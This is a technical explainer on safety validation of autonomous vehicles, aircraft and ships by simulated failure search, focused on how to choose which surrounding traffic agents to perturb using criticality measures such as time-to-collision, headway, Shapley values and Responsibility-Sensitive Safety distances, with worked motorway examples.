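# Choosing which surrounding agents to perturb in simulated failure search

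## Failure search in a crowded simulation

Developers of self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous systems do much of their safety testing in simulation. A program places the system being tested, called the system under test, in a simulated scene, varies what happens around it, and records whether it crashes or breaks some other safety rule. The surrounding agents are the other moving participants in the scene: cars, cyclists, pedestrians, ships, aircraft. A busy scene can hold dozens of them, and a search that interferes with them all is slow and takes a lot of computation. The search can instead score each agent with a criticality measure, an estimate of how dangerous it is to the system under test, and interfere only with the few that score highest. How much computation this saves, and which failures it misses, depends on how the search works.

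### Why developers search for failures

Mature safety systems fail too rarely for engineers to evaluate them by waiting for real failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions among jet transport aircraft at roughly one in every 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so that rate means one collision every eight or nine years. A manufacturer would need decades of data from fatal collisions to tell whether a new collision warning system was better than the old one.

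Simulation removes the danger of testing, but failures are still rare. If the simulator randomly samples traffic behaviour or sensor errors from a realistic model, a good system gets through nearly every run without failing. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this with a commercial planner for self-driving lorries, the software that decides how the vehicle should move. In 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours, the lorry never hit the vehicle merging into its lane. This is weak evidence of safety, because a planner that failed on average once in every thousand such runs would still have a 14% chance of finishing all 2,000 without a collision.

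A directed search uses the result of each run to decide what to try next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims for such a search: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most probable failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The distinction matters in traffic because a determined adversary can force almost any car to crash. If an oncoming driver swerves across the centre line at the last moment, the car cannot avoid the collision, and a developer learns little from it. Adaptive stress testing pursues the second aim, finding the most probable failure.

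### How adaptive stress testing works

The method dates from 2015, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account. It requires a simulator containing the system under test and its environment. The simulator must start a scene from a fixed initial state, advance it by one time step, and report whether it has ended. The developer also defines the failure event, for instance any contact between the car and another road user. The system under test can be a black box.

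At each time step, the search program chooses a disturbance, which is a change to the environment. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists pedestrians' accelerations, road friction, the paths of other cars and sensor noise as candidates. Choosing among agents matters for disturbances that affect a particular agent's behaviour, such as sudden braking by one car. An agent that the search does not perturb follows its nominal behaviour, which is set by the ordinary traffic model.

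*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) assigns a probability to each disturbance in its simulation. The nominal behaviour of all cars comes from a modified intelligent driver model, a standard formula for keeping a desired speed without running into the car in front. At each step of 0.18 seconds, a surrounding car goes undisturbed with probability 0.976. It brakes 1.5 m/s² harder than the formula dictates with probability 0.01, and 3 m/s² harder with probability 0.001. The remaining disturbances are the matching accelerations, a false turn signal and a change of mind about turning. Corso and colleagues chose these probabilities by hand because they lacked real driving data, and any weaknesses in such figures carry over to conclusions about which failure is most likely.

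The search then looks for the sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure and has the largest product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation at that moment. To steer towards it, the program receives a reward, a number it tries to make as large as possible over the whole run:

- when the run ends in a failure, a fixed bonus, which may be zero;
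- when the run ends without one, a penalty that grows with the miss distance, a measure of how far the system stayed from failing;
- at every other step, log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance just applied.

Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding up the step rewards gives the log-probability of the whole sequence. Suppose two ten-step sequences both cause a car crash in the simulation of Corso and colleagues. One contains a single step of hard braking (probability 0.001) and nine undisturbed steps, and its step rewards add up to −7.1. The other contains two steps of medium braking and eight undisturbed steps, and its rewards add up to −9.4. The first is about ten times as probable, so it gets the higher total. The penalty for a miss has to be large because the third rule subtracts very little for leaving every agent alone. With a small penalty, doing nothing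 would get the highest reward.

The program learns which disturbances earn high reward by reinforcement learning, or trial and error over many runs. The miss distance helps a good deal early on, when no run has yet produced a failure, because it distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful drive. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried and runs the promising branches more often. Their system under test came as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so they let the search choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same scene, so the search can return to an earlier moment by replaying them.

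Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for searching for the most likely failure. It exposes a weakness that engineers can repair, and its likelihood sets an upper limit on the likelihood of any other failure. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the method can get stuck at a local optimum. The limit also applies to each failure individually, so many improbable failures could together pose a considerable risk.

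### From aircraft to pedestrians, lorries and ships

The first system tested this way was ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lee and colleagues counted any approach within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally as a failure. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres before and between the system's instructions, with probabilities from a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. For the other 82 encounters, nobody can tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed one.

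Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot needs to react, so the pilot followed an instruction to climb when already below the other aircraft. Encounters among three aircraft produced near-collisions in 25 of 100 cases, but they began from different, artificial starting positions, so this rate is not comparable with the two-aircraft rate. One of the three-aircraft failures had no counterpart with two, so no test with a single intruder would reveal it. The systems coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same vertical instruction and drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew of the problem.

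*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. For each pedestrian, the search controlled six numbers per time step: acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. An undisturbed pedestrian held course. The paper compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. With one pedestrian starting two metres from the road, tree search needed about 491 million simulator steps and the neural network 800,000. Adding a second pedestrian raised these figures to 1.61 billion and one million. Starting position affected tree search more than the number of pedestrians did. When the single pedestrian started two metres further back, tree search needed only 1.85 million steps, because ordinary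 walking already led into the car's path.

The two-pedestrian case also shows a drawback of searches that cannot control agents separately. The car hit only one of the pedestrians. Tree search searched over random seeds, each of which set the behaviour of both pedestrians, so the one who escaped also made abrupt, improbable movements that lowered the likelihood of the whole sequence. The neural network could set each pedestrian's movements separately and found a smoother, more probable collision. In that collision, the other pedestrian still contributed by changing direction early, which brought the victim closer to the car.

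Some of the collisions were of little use to the car's designer because the pedestrian was to blame. The car was at fault for hitting the pedestrian who started further back, because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues proposed narrowing the definition of failure to collisions for which the car is responsible.

These early driving tests used simple academic driver models, but by 2026 the method had been applied to commercial software. After the 2,000 random runs without a collision, Warner and colleagues trained an adaptive stress test on the same lorry planner for 1,000 runs, which took about nine hours of computing. The trained search then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. It distorted only the lorry's perception of the nearest vehicle's position, so it was already selecting one agent by distance. Its failures mostly followed a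 single pattern. A rival method that trains a diffusion model, a neural network that generates new examples from noise, caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied and far more probable under the assumed sensor noise. A high collision count is therefore little evidence that a search has found the most likely collision. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly reports that falsification methods in general tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

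Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system by letting the search steer two other ships. An earlier version with one adversary had found only near-collisions. With two, the best-performing learning method produced collisions in about 67% of 100 traffic situations, averaged over five training runs. The second ship probably helped, since the system under test could respond to only one threat at a time. But they had also changed the reward, the learning method and the way the ships choose their routes, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra ship alone. Each training run with two adversaries generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

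Adaptive stress testing is now one of many failure-search methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups it with genetic algorithms that mutate traffic scenarios and with teams of adversarial agents that learn together. Some current work uses as few agents as possible. In *Dynasto* (2026), a single learned adversary car faces a single driving system, and a second search replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from other starting conditions.

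### Twenty surrounding agents

Each extra agent multiplies the possibilities, because the search must consider every combination of the agents' actions at every time step. With seven possible disturbances per car, four cars already allow 2,401 combinations per step, which Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer cut to 28 by letting only one car act at a time. Testing most of the combinations is also wasted effort, since a swerve by a car far behind, for example, seldom changes anything. Pruning restricts the disturbances to a selected subset of the agents. The others stay in the scene and keep their nominal behaviour, so the system under test still has to share the road with them. The selection should favour relevance, roughly the degree to which disturbing an agent can change whether the system fails. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer caution that simulations with fewer actors, or with actors who can do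 less, may lose the complexity that rare but important failures need. Pruning carries much the same risk, because the agents it leaves out never do anything unexpected.

An invented motorway scene makes the choice concrete. The system under test drives at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with twenty surrounding agents.

| Agent | Position relative to the system under test | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 20 m ahead, same lane | 25 m/s |
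| Lorry B | 120 m ahead, same lane | 10 m/s |
| Car C | alongside, next lane | 25 m/s |
| Car D | 15 m behind, same lane | 25 m/s |
| Sixteen others | more than 150 m away | various |

Of the four named vehicles, only the lorry is getting closer to the system under test, by 15 metres every second. A, C and D are holding their distance for now, but their speeds can change under nominal behaviour, without any disturbance from the search. Car A is 100 metres behind the lorry and gaining on it, so under any sensible traffic model it will soon brake or change lanes. A search could make A brake much harder than it otherwise would, push C across the lane marking, or delay D's reaction when the cars ahead slow down. It could also use its runs to perturb the sixteen distant vehicles. If A brakes hard, the system under test might avoid it by moving into the next lane, but C is there, and D is close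 behind.

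## What makes an agent relevant to a failure

In the motorway scene, car C drives right beside the system under test but comes no nearer, while lorry B is 120 metres ahead and closing fast. Which of them is more critical depends on what "critical" means. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) finds the term ambiguous in both research and industry, and defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. That definition rates a whole situation, but a search that picks agents needs a score for each one. The literature offers at least four kinds of score, which can rank the same agents differently.

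### Four meanings of "critical"

Physical closeness to collision is the easiest to calculate, because it depends only on where the vehicles are and how they move. It can be measured as the distance between an agent and the system under test, or as the time until they would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. The testing tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ranks the other vehicles by how near they came to the tested car, then gives the nearest one a random steering angle. In the motorway scene, C is the most critical agent by distance but poses no threat by time, which makes B the most urgent at eight seconds.

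An agent influences the system's decisions if the system would act differently without it. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) defines a risky object as one that influences the driver's behaviour. *Potential Field as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (2024) describes how to calculate this influence. A program paints the object out of the video, a model predicts again whether the driver would stop, and the change in the model's score is the object's risk. For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second recording from a self-driving car and mark every agent that affected its driving. An agent counted if any one of them marked it, yet on average only 13% of agents did. Those agents were 28.4 metres from the car on average, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents, so distance is a rough guide to influence.

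An agent's influence on the system differs from the danger it poses. In the early pedestrian-crossing tests, the car hit a pedestrian who had no influence on it until it was too late to avoid the collision. A lead car that the system follows at a safe distance for an hour, on the other hand, sets the system's speed the whole time and may never endanger it.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines an event as a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and some alternative to the event would have prevented the outcome. In failure search, the outcome is a crash and the event is one agent's disturbance. A program can test for but-for causation by rerunning the failed simulation with that agent back on its nominal behaviour and every other disturbance unchanged. If the crash no longer happens, the agent's disturbance was a but-for cause.

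An agent can be relevant to a failure even if no measure of direct influence would pick it out. Roelofs and colleagues describe a queue of five cars in front of the tested car. If the first car brakes, the braking can pass down the queue until the car directly ahead brakes too. They expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead, even though no one else would have braked if the first car hadn't.

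An agent's contribution to the total probability of failure also takes account of how often the danger arises. It is the difference

P(failure) − P(failure when the agent keeps to its nominal behaviour)

where all the other agents vary at random as they would in traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, use a related quantity that a program can calculate at each moment. They define the criticality of a manoeuvre as the probability that a driver would make it, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to a crash with the tested car. Suppose drivers make a certain swerve once in a million opportunities, and it causes a crash nine times in ten. Its criticality is 0.0000009. Braking that happens once in a hundred opportunities and causes a crash once in a thousand has a criticality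 of 0.00001, eleven times as high. A but-for test on a run that ended with the swerve would still name the swerving car as the cause, with no hint of how rare the manoeuvre is.

The kind of relevance needed for pruning is closest to but-for causation, but it must cover every failure a search could find, not just one already found. Closeness and influence are approximations of it that take less computation. An agent's contribution to the probability of failure matters most when the aim is to find likely failures or estimate how often failures happen.

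### Smallest failure sets

Some failures need disturbances from several agents, so relevance is best defined for sets of agents. For any set S, let v(S) be 1 if some permitted disturbance of the agents in S leads to a failure within the horizon (how far ahead the search looks) while all other agents behave nominally, and 0 otherwise. A smallest failure set is a set with v(S) = 1 that no longer produces a failure if any of its members are left out. It need not be the failure set with the fewest members in the scene, since one scene can contain a smallest failure set of one agent and another of three.

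Debugging research has a similar idea called scenario simplification. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding a minimal subset of the things in a scene under which the same failure still occurs. Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) generate such minimal scenes because a crowded scene makes it hard to understand why the system failed. Simplification starts from a known failure, whereas pruning requires guessing which agents are relevant before the search has found one.

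Even after a failure is known, finding a smallest set of agents that reproduces it can take many tests. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, point out that testing alone can show that a set is minimal only by trying every smaller subset, which for twenty agents means over a million tests. Their algorithm, delta debugging, repeatedly splits the set into parts and keeps any part that still produces the failure. It guarantees only that no single member of the final set can be dropped, so dropping two at once might still preserve the failure. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n tests for n members, or 460 for twenty agents.

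Finding a smallest failure set is much easier if adding agents to a failing set can never undo the failure. This is true of v(S), since the search can always leave the extra agents undisturbed. Dropping agents one at a time, and putting back any whose absence prevents the failure, then yields a smallest failure set in at most twenty tests. But each test is itself a search, and a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. Rerunning the recorded disturbances from one failed run takes only one simulation per test, but with this method adding an agent can undo a failure. For example, one car's braking may open a gap that lets the system escape another car.

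### Two disturbances that are harmless alone

Cars A and C show what happens when a failure needs two agents. Suppose the motorway has three lanes, with the system under test in the slow lane, C beside it in the middle lane and the fast lane free. The system takes one second to react and can then brake exactly as hard as A.

If A alone brakes hard, the system travels 25 metres before its own brakes come on. The gap was 20 metres, so the system cannot avoid a collision just by braking. It signals and swerves into the middle lane, and C, following its nominal behaviour, moves into the fast lane to make room. If C alone drifts towards the slow lane, the system brakes gently and lets it in. If A brakes hard while C drifts, the system can neither stop in time nor change lane, and it hits A.

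When a method disturbs one agent at a time, neither A nor C causes a crash. Both score zero, the same as a car 200 metres away, even though together they form a smallest failure set. A graded score would rank A higher, because its braking produces a near miss, but C would still rank low, because its drift produces only gentle braking. A search that then leaves out C can't find this crash however long it runs, so recall for failures that need several agents should be measured separately.

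The but-for test gives the opposite result. Returning either car to its nominal behaviour prevents the joint crash, so both are but-for causes. But the test can be applied only after the crash has been found. It also misses causes when either of two events would have been enough. In Halpern's example, a forest burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have started the fire. Neither is a but-for cause, because the forest would have burned without it. Roelofs and colleagues raise the same problem for influence scores: if two pedestrians block a car's path, deleting one of them changes nothing.

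*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes the usual repair: an event also counts as a cause if it is a but-for cause under some suitable condition. The difficulty is choosing the condition. Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players, avoid the choice by averaging over all possible groups of other agents. For n agents, agent i receives

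φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. An equivalent recipe is to add the agents in a random order, credit each with the change in v when it joins, and average over all orders. With A and C, whichever car joins second turns no crash into a crash and takes the whole credit. Each car comes second in half of the orders, so each receives ½. The other eighteen agents receive zero.

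| Which disturbances cause the crash | Score from disturbing one agent alone | Score from removing one agent from the joint disturbance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and C together | 0 each | 1 each | ½ each |
| Either A or C | 1 each | 0 each | ½ each |

Shapley values therefore give the cars credit in both kinds of case but can't distinguish the two. This matters for pruning, because the search can drop one car if either is enough to cause the crash, but must keep both if the crash needs both. Ranking by Shapley value can also separate agents that are needed together. Suppose D can cause a crash on its own by accelerating into the back of the system under test, while A and C can cause one only together. D then receives ⅔, and A and C receive ⅙ each. A search limited to the two highest-ranked agents would take D and either A or C, so it would never find the crash that A and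 C cause together.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n agents takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard shortcut of sampling random orders. With twenty agents, 100 orders still require up to 2,000 evaluations, and each evaluation is a search. Selecting agents this way could easily take more computation than perturbing them all. Shapley values are more practical for explaining a known failure, where each evaluation is one rerun.

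### Why the same agent can matter in one test and not in another

Relevance depends first on the policy under test, the rules by which the system chooses its actions. If the system never changed lane, it would hit A whenever A braked hard, and C would be irrelevant. If it kept 40 metres behind the car in front, it could stop in time whatever C did.

Jost and colleagues offer some evidence that relevance varies even between near-identical systems. They studied neural networks that predict where a vehicle will go, and used Shapley values to measure whether each surrounding agent made the prediction better or worse. For five copies of one network that differed only in their random training seeds, the results on which agents helped matched little more than they would by chance. Repeated runs of a single copy gave consistent results. The evidence is indirect because these networks predict paths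 and do not drive, but it is a reason to recalculate relevance scores after retraining a system. When the tested car's behavior is unknown, Feng and colleagues calculate criticality using simpler driver models in its place. They acknowledge that the method's efficiency depends on how closely these models match the car.

Whether an agent matters can depend on the horizon. At its present speed, the system under test covers 75 metres in three seconds, so with a three-second horizon it could not reach lorry B even if B stopped dead. With a horizon of ten seconds, B becomes one of the most important vehicles in the scene. An agent's relevance can also depend on which disturbances are permitted. If the search can only make cars brake, C can no longer drift into the slow lane, so the joint crash cannot happen.

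Scores also change during a run. Before A brakes, disturbing C alone is harmless. Once A has braked and the system has started to swerve, C's drift determines whether there is a crash, so its score jumps from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues recalculate criticality every second and disturb at most one vehicle at any moment, so the simulation can disturb different vehicles in sequence. In one of the crashes they produced, the tested car changed lane to avoid a vehicle cutting in and then collided with a second vehicle cutting in. Disturbances that must happen simultaneously are harder to produce this way.

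They justify limiting the choice to one vehicle with US crash records for 2018, in which 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. This figure may understate the role of third vehicles. When A and C act together, the system under test hits only A, so a crash report could well record two vehicles and leave out C.

### What the unselected agents do

These scores are undefined until the developer decides what an agent does when the search is not disturbing it. Shapley values have the same issue when applied to prediction. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the result depends on whether the program replaces a missing input with random samples or a fixed value, or removes it. A driving simulator has four main options for an undisturbed agent, and they give different results when the search makes A brake but has not selected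 C.

| Treatment of C | What C does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Is absent | The system swerves into an empty lane |
| Replay of a recorded path | Stays in the middle lane beside the system | The system crashes, although the search disturbed only A |
| Nominal reaction | Moves over | The system swerves safely |
| Natural random variation | Usually moves over, very occasionally drifts | The system nearly always escapes |

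Deleting an agent rules out every failure in which it plays any part, even as an obstacle. Without C, the system always has an escape route, and without D, it can brake as hard as it can with no risk of being hit from behind. Deletion can also disturb the system under test. When Roelofs and colleagues removed all the agents that no labeller had marked as affecting the car, the error of the path-prediction models they tested rose or fell by 25–38%. A crash in the reduced scene may therefore not occur in the full one, and vice versa.

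Replay keeps the agent on a path recorded in real traffic, whatever happens around it. This rules out failures that depend on an unselected agent's response, such as cars braking one after another in a queue or D reacting too late. It also produces false failures, because replayed cars cannot give way. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ReactSim-Bench*, using 2,636 scenes where the tested car departs from its recorded path in a way that requires other vehicles to react. With every other vehicle on replay, the tested car was in a collision in 83% of the scenes. They chose difficult scenes, so the rate in ordinary tests would be lower.

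Agents that react nominally avoid many of these false collisions. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving simulator, uses the intelligent driver model for these agents and reports that scenes also run for longer before breaking down. The simulator does not do this for pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. When unselected agents react nominally, the search cannot find any failure that needs one of them to do something outside the traffic model. The other drivers can also be too considerate. Feng and colleagues describe the intelligent driver model as collision-free by design, but a real driver in C's place might not move over in time.

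Models that learn from recorded traffic can also make surrounding vehicles hit the tested car. Zhang and colleagues counted how many vehicles per scene did so through their own fault. The average was 0.98 under replay and 0.14 with the best learned model. It fell to 0.01 when that model also controlled the tested car, since the model could then coordinate all the vehicles' movements. A traffic model that looks safe when it controls every vehicle may therefore be much less reliable around a car it doesn't control.

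When unselected agents vary randomly as they do in natural traffic, any behavior the traffic model can produce remains possible. Feng and colleagues have each unselected vehicle draw one of 33 actions every second, with probabilities from recorded driving, which helps them estimate failure rates without bias. But in a search, this means C drifts only by chance. If C drifts at the right moment once in 10,000 runs, the search would need about 10,000 runs in which A brakes to produce one crash.

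Randomness also weakens the but-for test. If the crash disappears after A returns to its nominal behaviour, that may be because C happened to act differently on the second run. A developer then has to run both versions many times and compare their crash rates. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses how to find minimal failing inputs when the same test can fail on one run and pass on the next.

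## Time-to-collision and other time and distance scores

A program can calculate physical closeness scores from only the positions and velocities at one moment, so it can rate all twenty agents in the motorway scene without running the simulator. Traffic researchers developed many of these scores to study human drivers, and Westhofen and colleagues advise great care in applying them to automated driving.

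### Time-to-collision

Crashes at any one place are rare, so traffic engineers looked for a way to learn from near-misses. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed measuring the danger by the time left until the two vehicles collide. For a vehicle following another in the same lane,

time-to-collision = gap ÷ closing speed

where the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the score is infinite. In the motorway scene, lorry B scores 8 seconds, while cars A, C and D all score infinity.

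The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and direction. Westhofen and colleagues define the score more generally, as the shortest time until two vehicles collide under a chosen model of their motion, so a developer could include braking or turning. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, and *AuthSim* (2025), a generator of dangerous ones, use the constant-speed version.

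Published figures are not always comparable. *SG-CADVLM* (2026), another scenario generator, divides the distance by the size of the relative velocity and ignores its direction. As printed, that formula gives a value of 3 seconds for a car 30 metres ahead that is pulling away at 10 m/s. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), "time-to-collision" means the time from the start of a run to the crash, so its average of 17.41 seconds doesn't measure how threatening any agent was beforehand.

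### When car A brakes

The constant-speed assumption breaks down for car A. In the earlier example the system under test could brake as hard as A. Suppose instead that A brakes at 8 m/s², while the system takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². Measured from the system's starting point, their positions in metres after t seconds are:

- car A: 20 + 25t − 4t²
- the system, once the first second has passed: 25t − 3(t − 1)²

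Subtracting one from the other gives the remaining gap:

23 − 6t − t²

The gap reaches zero at t = √32 − 3, or about 2.7 seconds. A is then moving at 3.7 m/s and the system at 15 m/s, so the system hits A at a relative speed of about 11 m/s, or 41 km/h. The crash comes more than five seconds before the system would have reached the lorry, yet time-to-collision ranks the lorry first and gives A no urgency.

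About a third of a second after A starts to brake, its time-to-collision falls below the lorry's. But in a failure search, A will brake that hard only if the search has already selected it. Recalculating the scores during the run still helps in this scene, because even under its nominal behaviour A will have to slow down for the lorry, and the system will then start closing on A. Without the lorry, A could stay 20 metres ahead indefinitely with an infinite score.

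### Headway, encroachment and required braking

Time headway is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed. It is 0.8 seconds for A and 4.8 seconds for B, so it reverses their order. D follows the system at 0.6 seconds. Headway shows how much time a driver would have to react if the leader braked, and Westhofen and colleagues note that several countries use it to recommend following distances and set fines. But it ignores the leader's speed, so a broken-down car 20 metres ahead would also score 0.8 seconds, even though the system would hit it in that time.

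At junctions, time-to-collision is usually infinite because a constant-speed prediction rarely puts two vehicles at the crossing point at the same instant, even if their paths cross. A small change in one vehicle's heading can also make the score jump between a few seconds and infinity. Westhofen and colleagues suggest treating vehicles as shapes instead of points, which only partly solves this.

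Post-encroachment time is better suited to crossing paths. It measures the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the crossing point one second before the system arrives, the post-encroachment time is one second, even if the two were never on course to collide. This is useful to a failure search because it suggests that delaying the cyclist by about a second would be enough to cause a crash. The true value is available only after both have passed, so a program that selects agents beforehand has to use a predictive version, which estimates both arrival times from current motion.

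Required deceleration takes account of how hard a vehicle would have to brake. If the leader keeps a constant speed, it is

(closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

For the lorry, the required deceleration is 0.9 m/s², which is gentle braking. The system could wait up to 6.75 seconds, its time-to-brake, and still avoid the lorry by braking at 6 m/s². The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking available, and a value of 1 or more means that braking alone cannot prevent the collision. For A, this number starts at zero because the closing speed is zero. One second after A begins to brake, the system needs 9.2 m/s² to stop behind it but can brake at only 6 m/s², so the brake threat number is about 1.5.

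A developer can remove that initial zero by assuming the other vehicles are about to brake. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) calculates required deceleration as if every other vehicle suddenly braked at 3.4 m/s². With no reaction delay, the system would then have to brake at 2.8 m/s² to avoid hitting A and 2.3 m/s² to avoid hitting the lorry, so A ranks above the lorry.

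No single measure suits every kind of scene. Westhofen and colleagues worked through the example of a developer looking for critical cases of a vehicle turning left across oncoming traffic. They started with 43 measures and discarded time-to-collision, time-to-brake and headway, but kept post-encroachment time and required acceleration. They acknowledge that most of their ratings rest on expert judgement.

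### Assuming the leader will brake as hard as it can

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted a precise version of the legal duty to take reasonable care, which a developer could prove that a car obeys. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is

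d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and must then brake at b or harder. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

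If the system does not accelerate during the response time, the figures from the crash calculation give a safe distance behind A of 25 + 52 − 39 = 38 metres. The actual gap is 20 metres, so A counts as dangerous under the rule even before it brakes. If the system might be accelerating at 2 m/s² when A brakes, the safe distance rises to 48 metres. Without that acceleration, the safe distance behind the lorry is 71 metres, and the actual gap is 120 metres.

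| Agent | Time-to-collision | Time headway | Required deceleration at present speeds | Safe distance | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | infinite | 0.8 s | 0 | 38 m | 20 m |
| Lorry B | 8 s | 4.8 s | 0.9 m/s² | 71 m | 120 m |
| Car C | infinite | does not apply | 0 | separate sideways rule | alongside |
| Car D, behind the system | infinite | 0.6 s | 0 | 25 m | 15 m |

The figure for D assumes that D reacts and brakes as the system does. For cars approaching each other in one lane, the rule adds their stopping distances together because both share responsibility for avoiding a crash, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. Two cars each travelling at 25 m/s, with the same reaction time and brakes, would need 154 metres between them.

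Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which responds properly whenever the distance becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B. The guarantee fails if B is too low and the front car brakes harder, but an infinite B would force the rear car to treat every car ahead as standing still, which in the motorway scene means keeping 77 metres back. The researchers want regulators to set such values. In a failure search, a natural choice for B is the hardest braking the search may impose, because a lower value could leave out an agent that a permitted disturbance would make dangerous.

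The rule takes little computation because the program can check each surrounding car separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it so that each check limits how much the program's own car may accelerate, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. This suits a driving policy better than a search for joint failures. The rule counts a neighbour as dangerous only if the distances both along and across the road are too short, so C probably counts as safe while it stays in its lane. But C is one of the two cars in the smallest failure set, in which A brakes while C drifts.

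*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* brought these rules into failure search in 2019. The rules still have gaps, and Westhofen and colleagues point to slopes, changing road surfaces and perception errors. They also dropped the rule from their left-turn example because a yes-or-no answer cannot be used for ranking. A developer could instead rank agents by the shortfall in metres, which puts A (18 metres short) ahead of D (10 metres short).

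### Modified tau in aircraft

Aircraft on nearly parallel courses present the same difficulty, since they can be very close while the distance between them hardly changes. "Tau" is the aviation name for time-to-collision, −r ÷ ṙ, where r is the distance between the aircraft and ṙ is its rate of change, which is negative while they approach. Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, describes the adjusted version in TCAS, the collision avoidance system that airliners carried at the time:

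modified tau = −(r² − DMOD²) ÷ (r × ṙ)

DMOD is a fixed distance, and modified tau is zero for any aircraft closer than that. It was meant to allow for an intruder that accelerates towards the other aircraft at a third of the acceleration due to gravity. With a DMOD of 2 kilometres, the adjustment makes little difference for an aircraft 10 kilometres away and closing at 250 m/s, giving 38 seconds instead of 40. For one 2.2 kilometres away and closing at 15 m/s, it cuts the estimate from 147 seconds to 25. A road version with a DMOD of 38 metres would give car A a score of zero, but a car just outside that distance and travelling at the same speed as the system would still score infinity.

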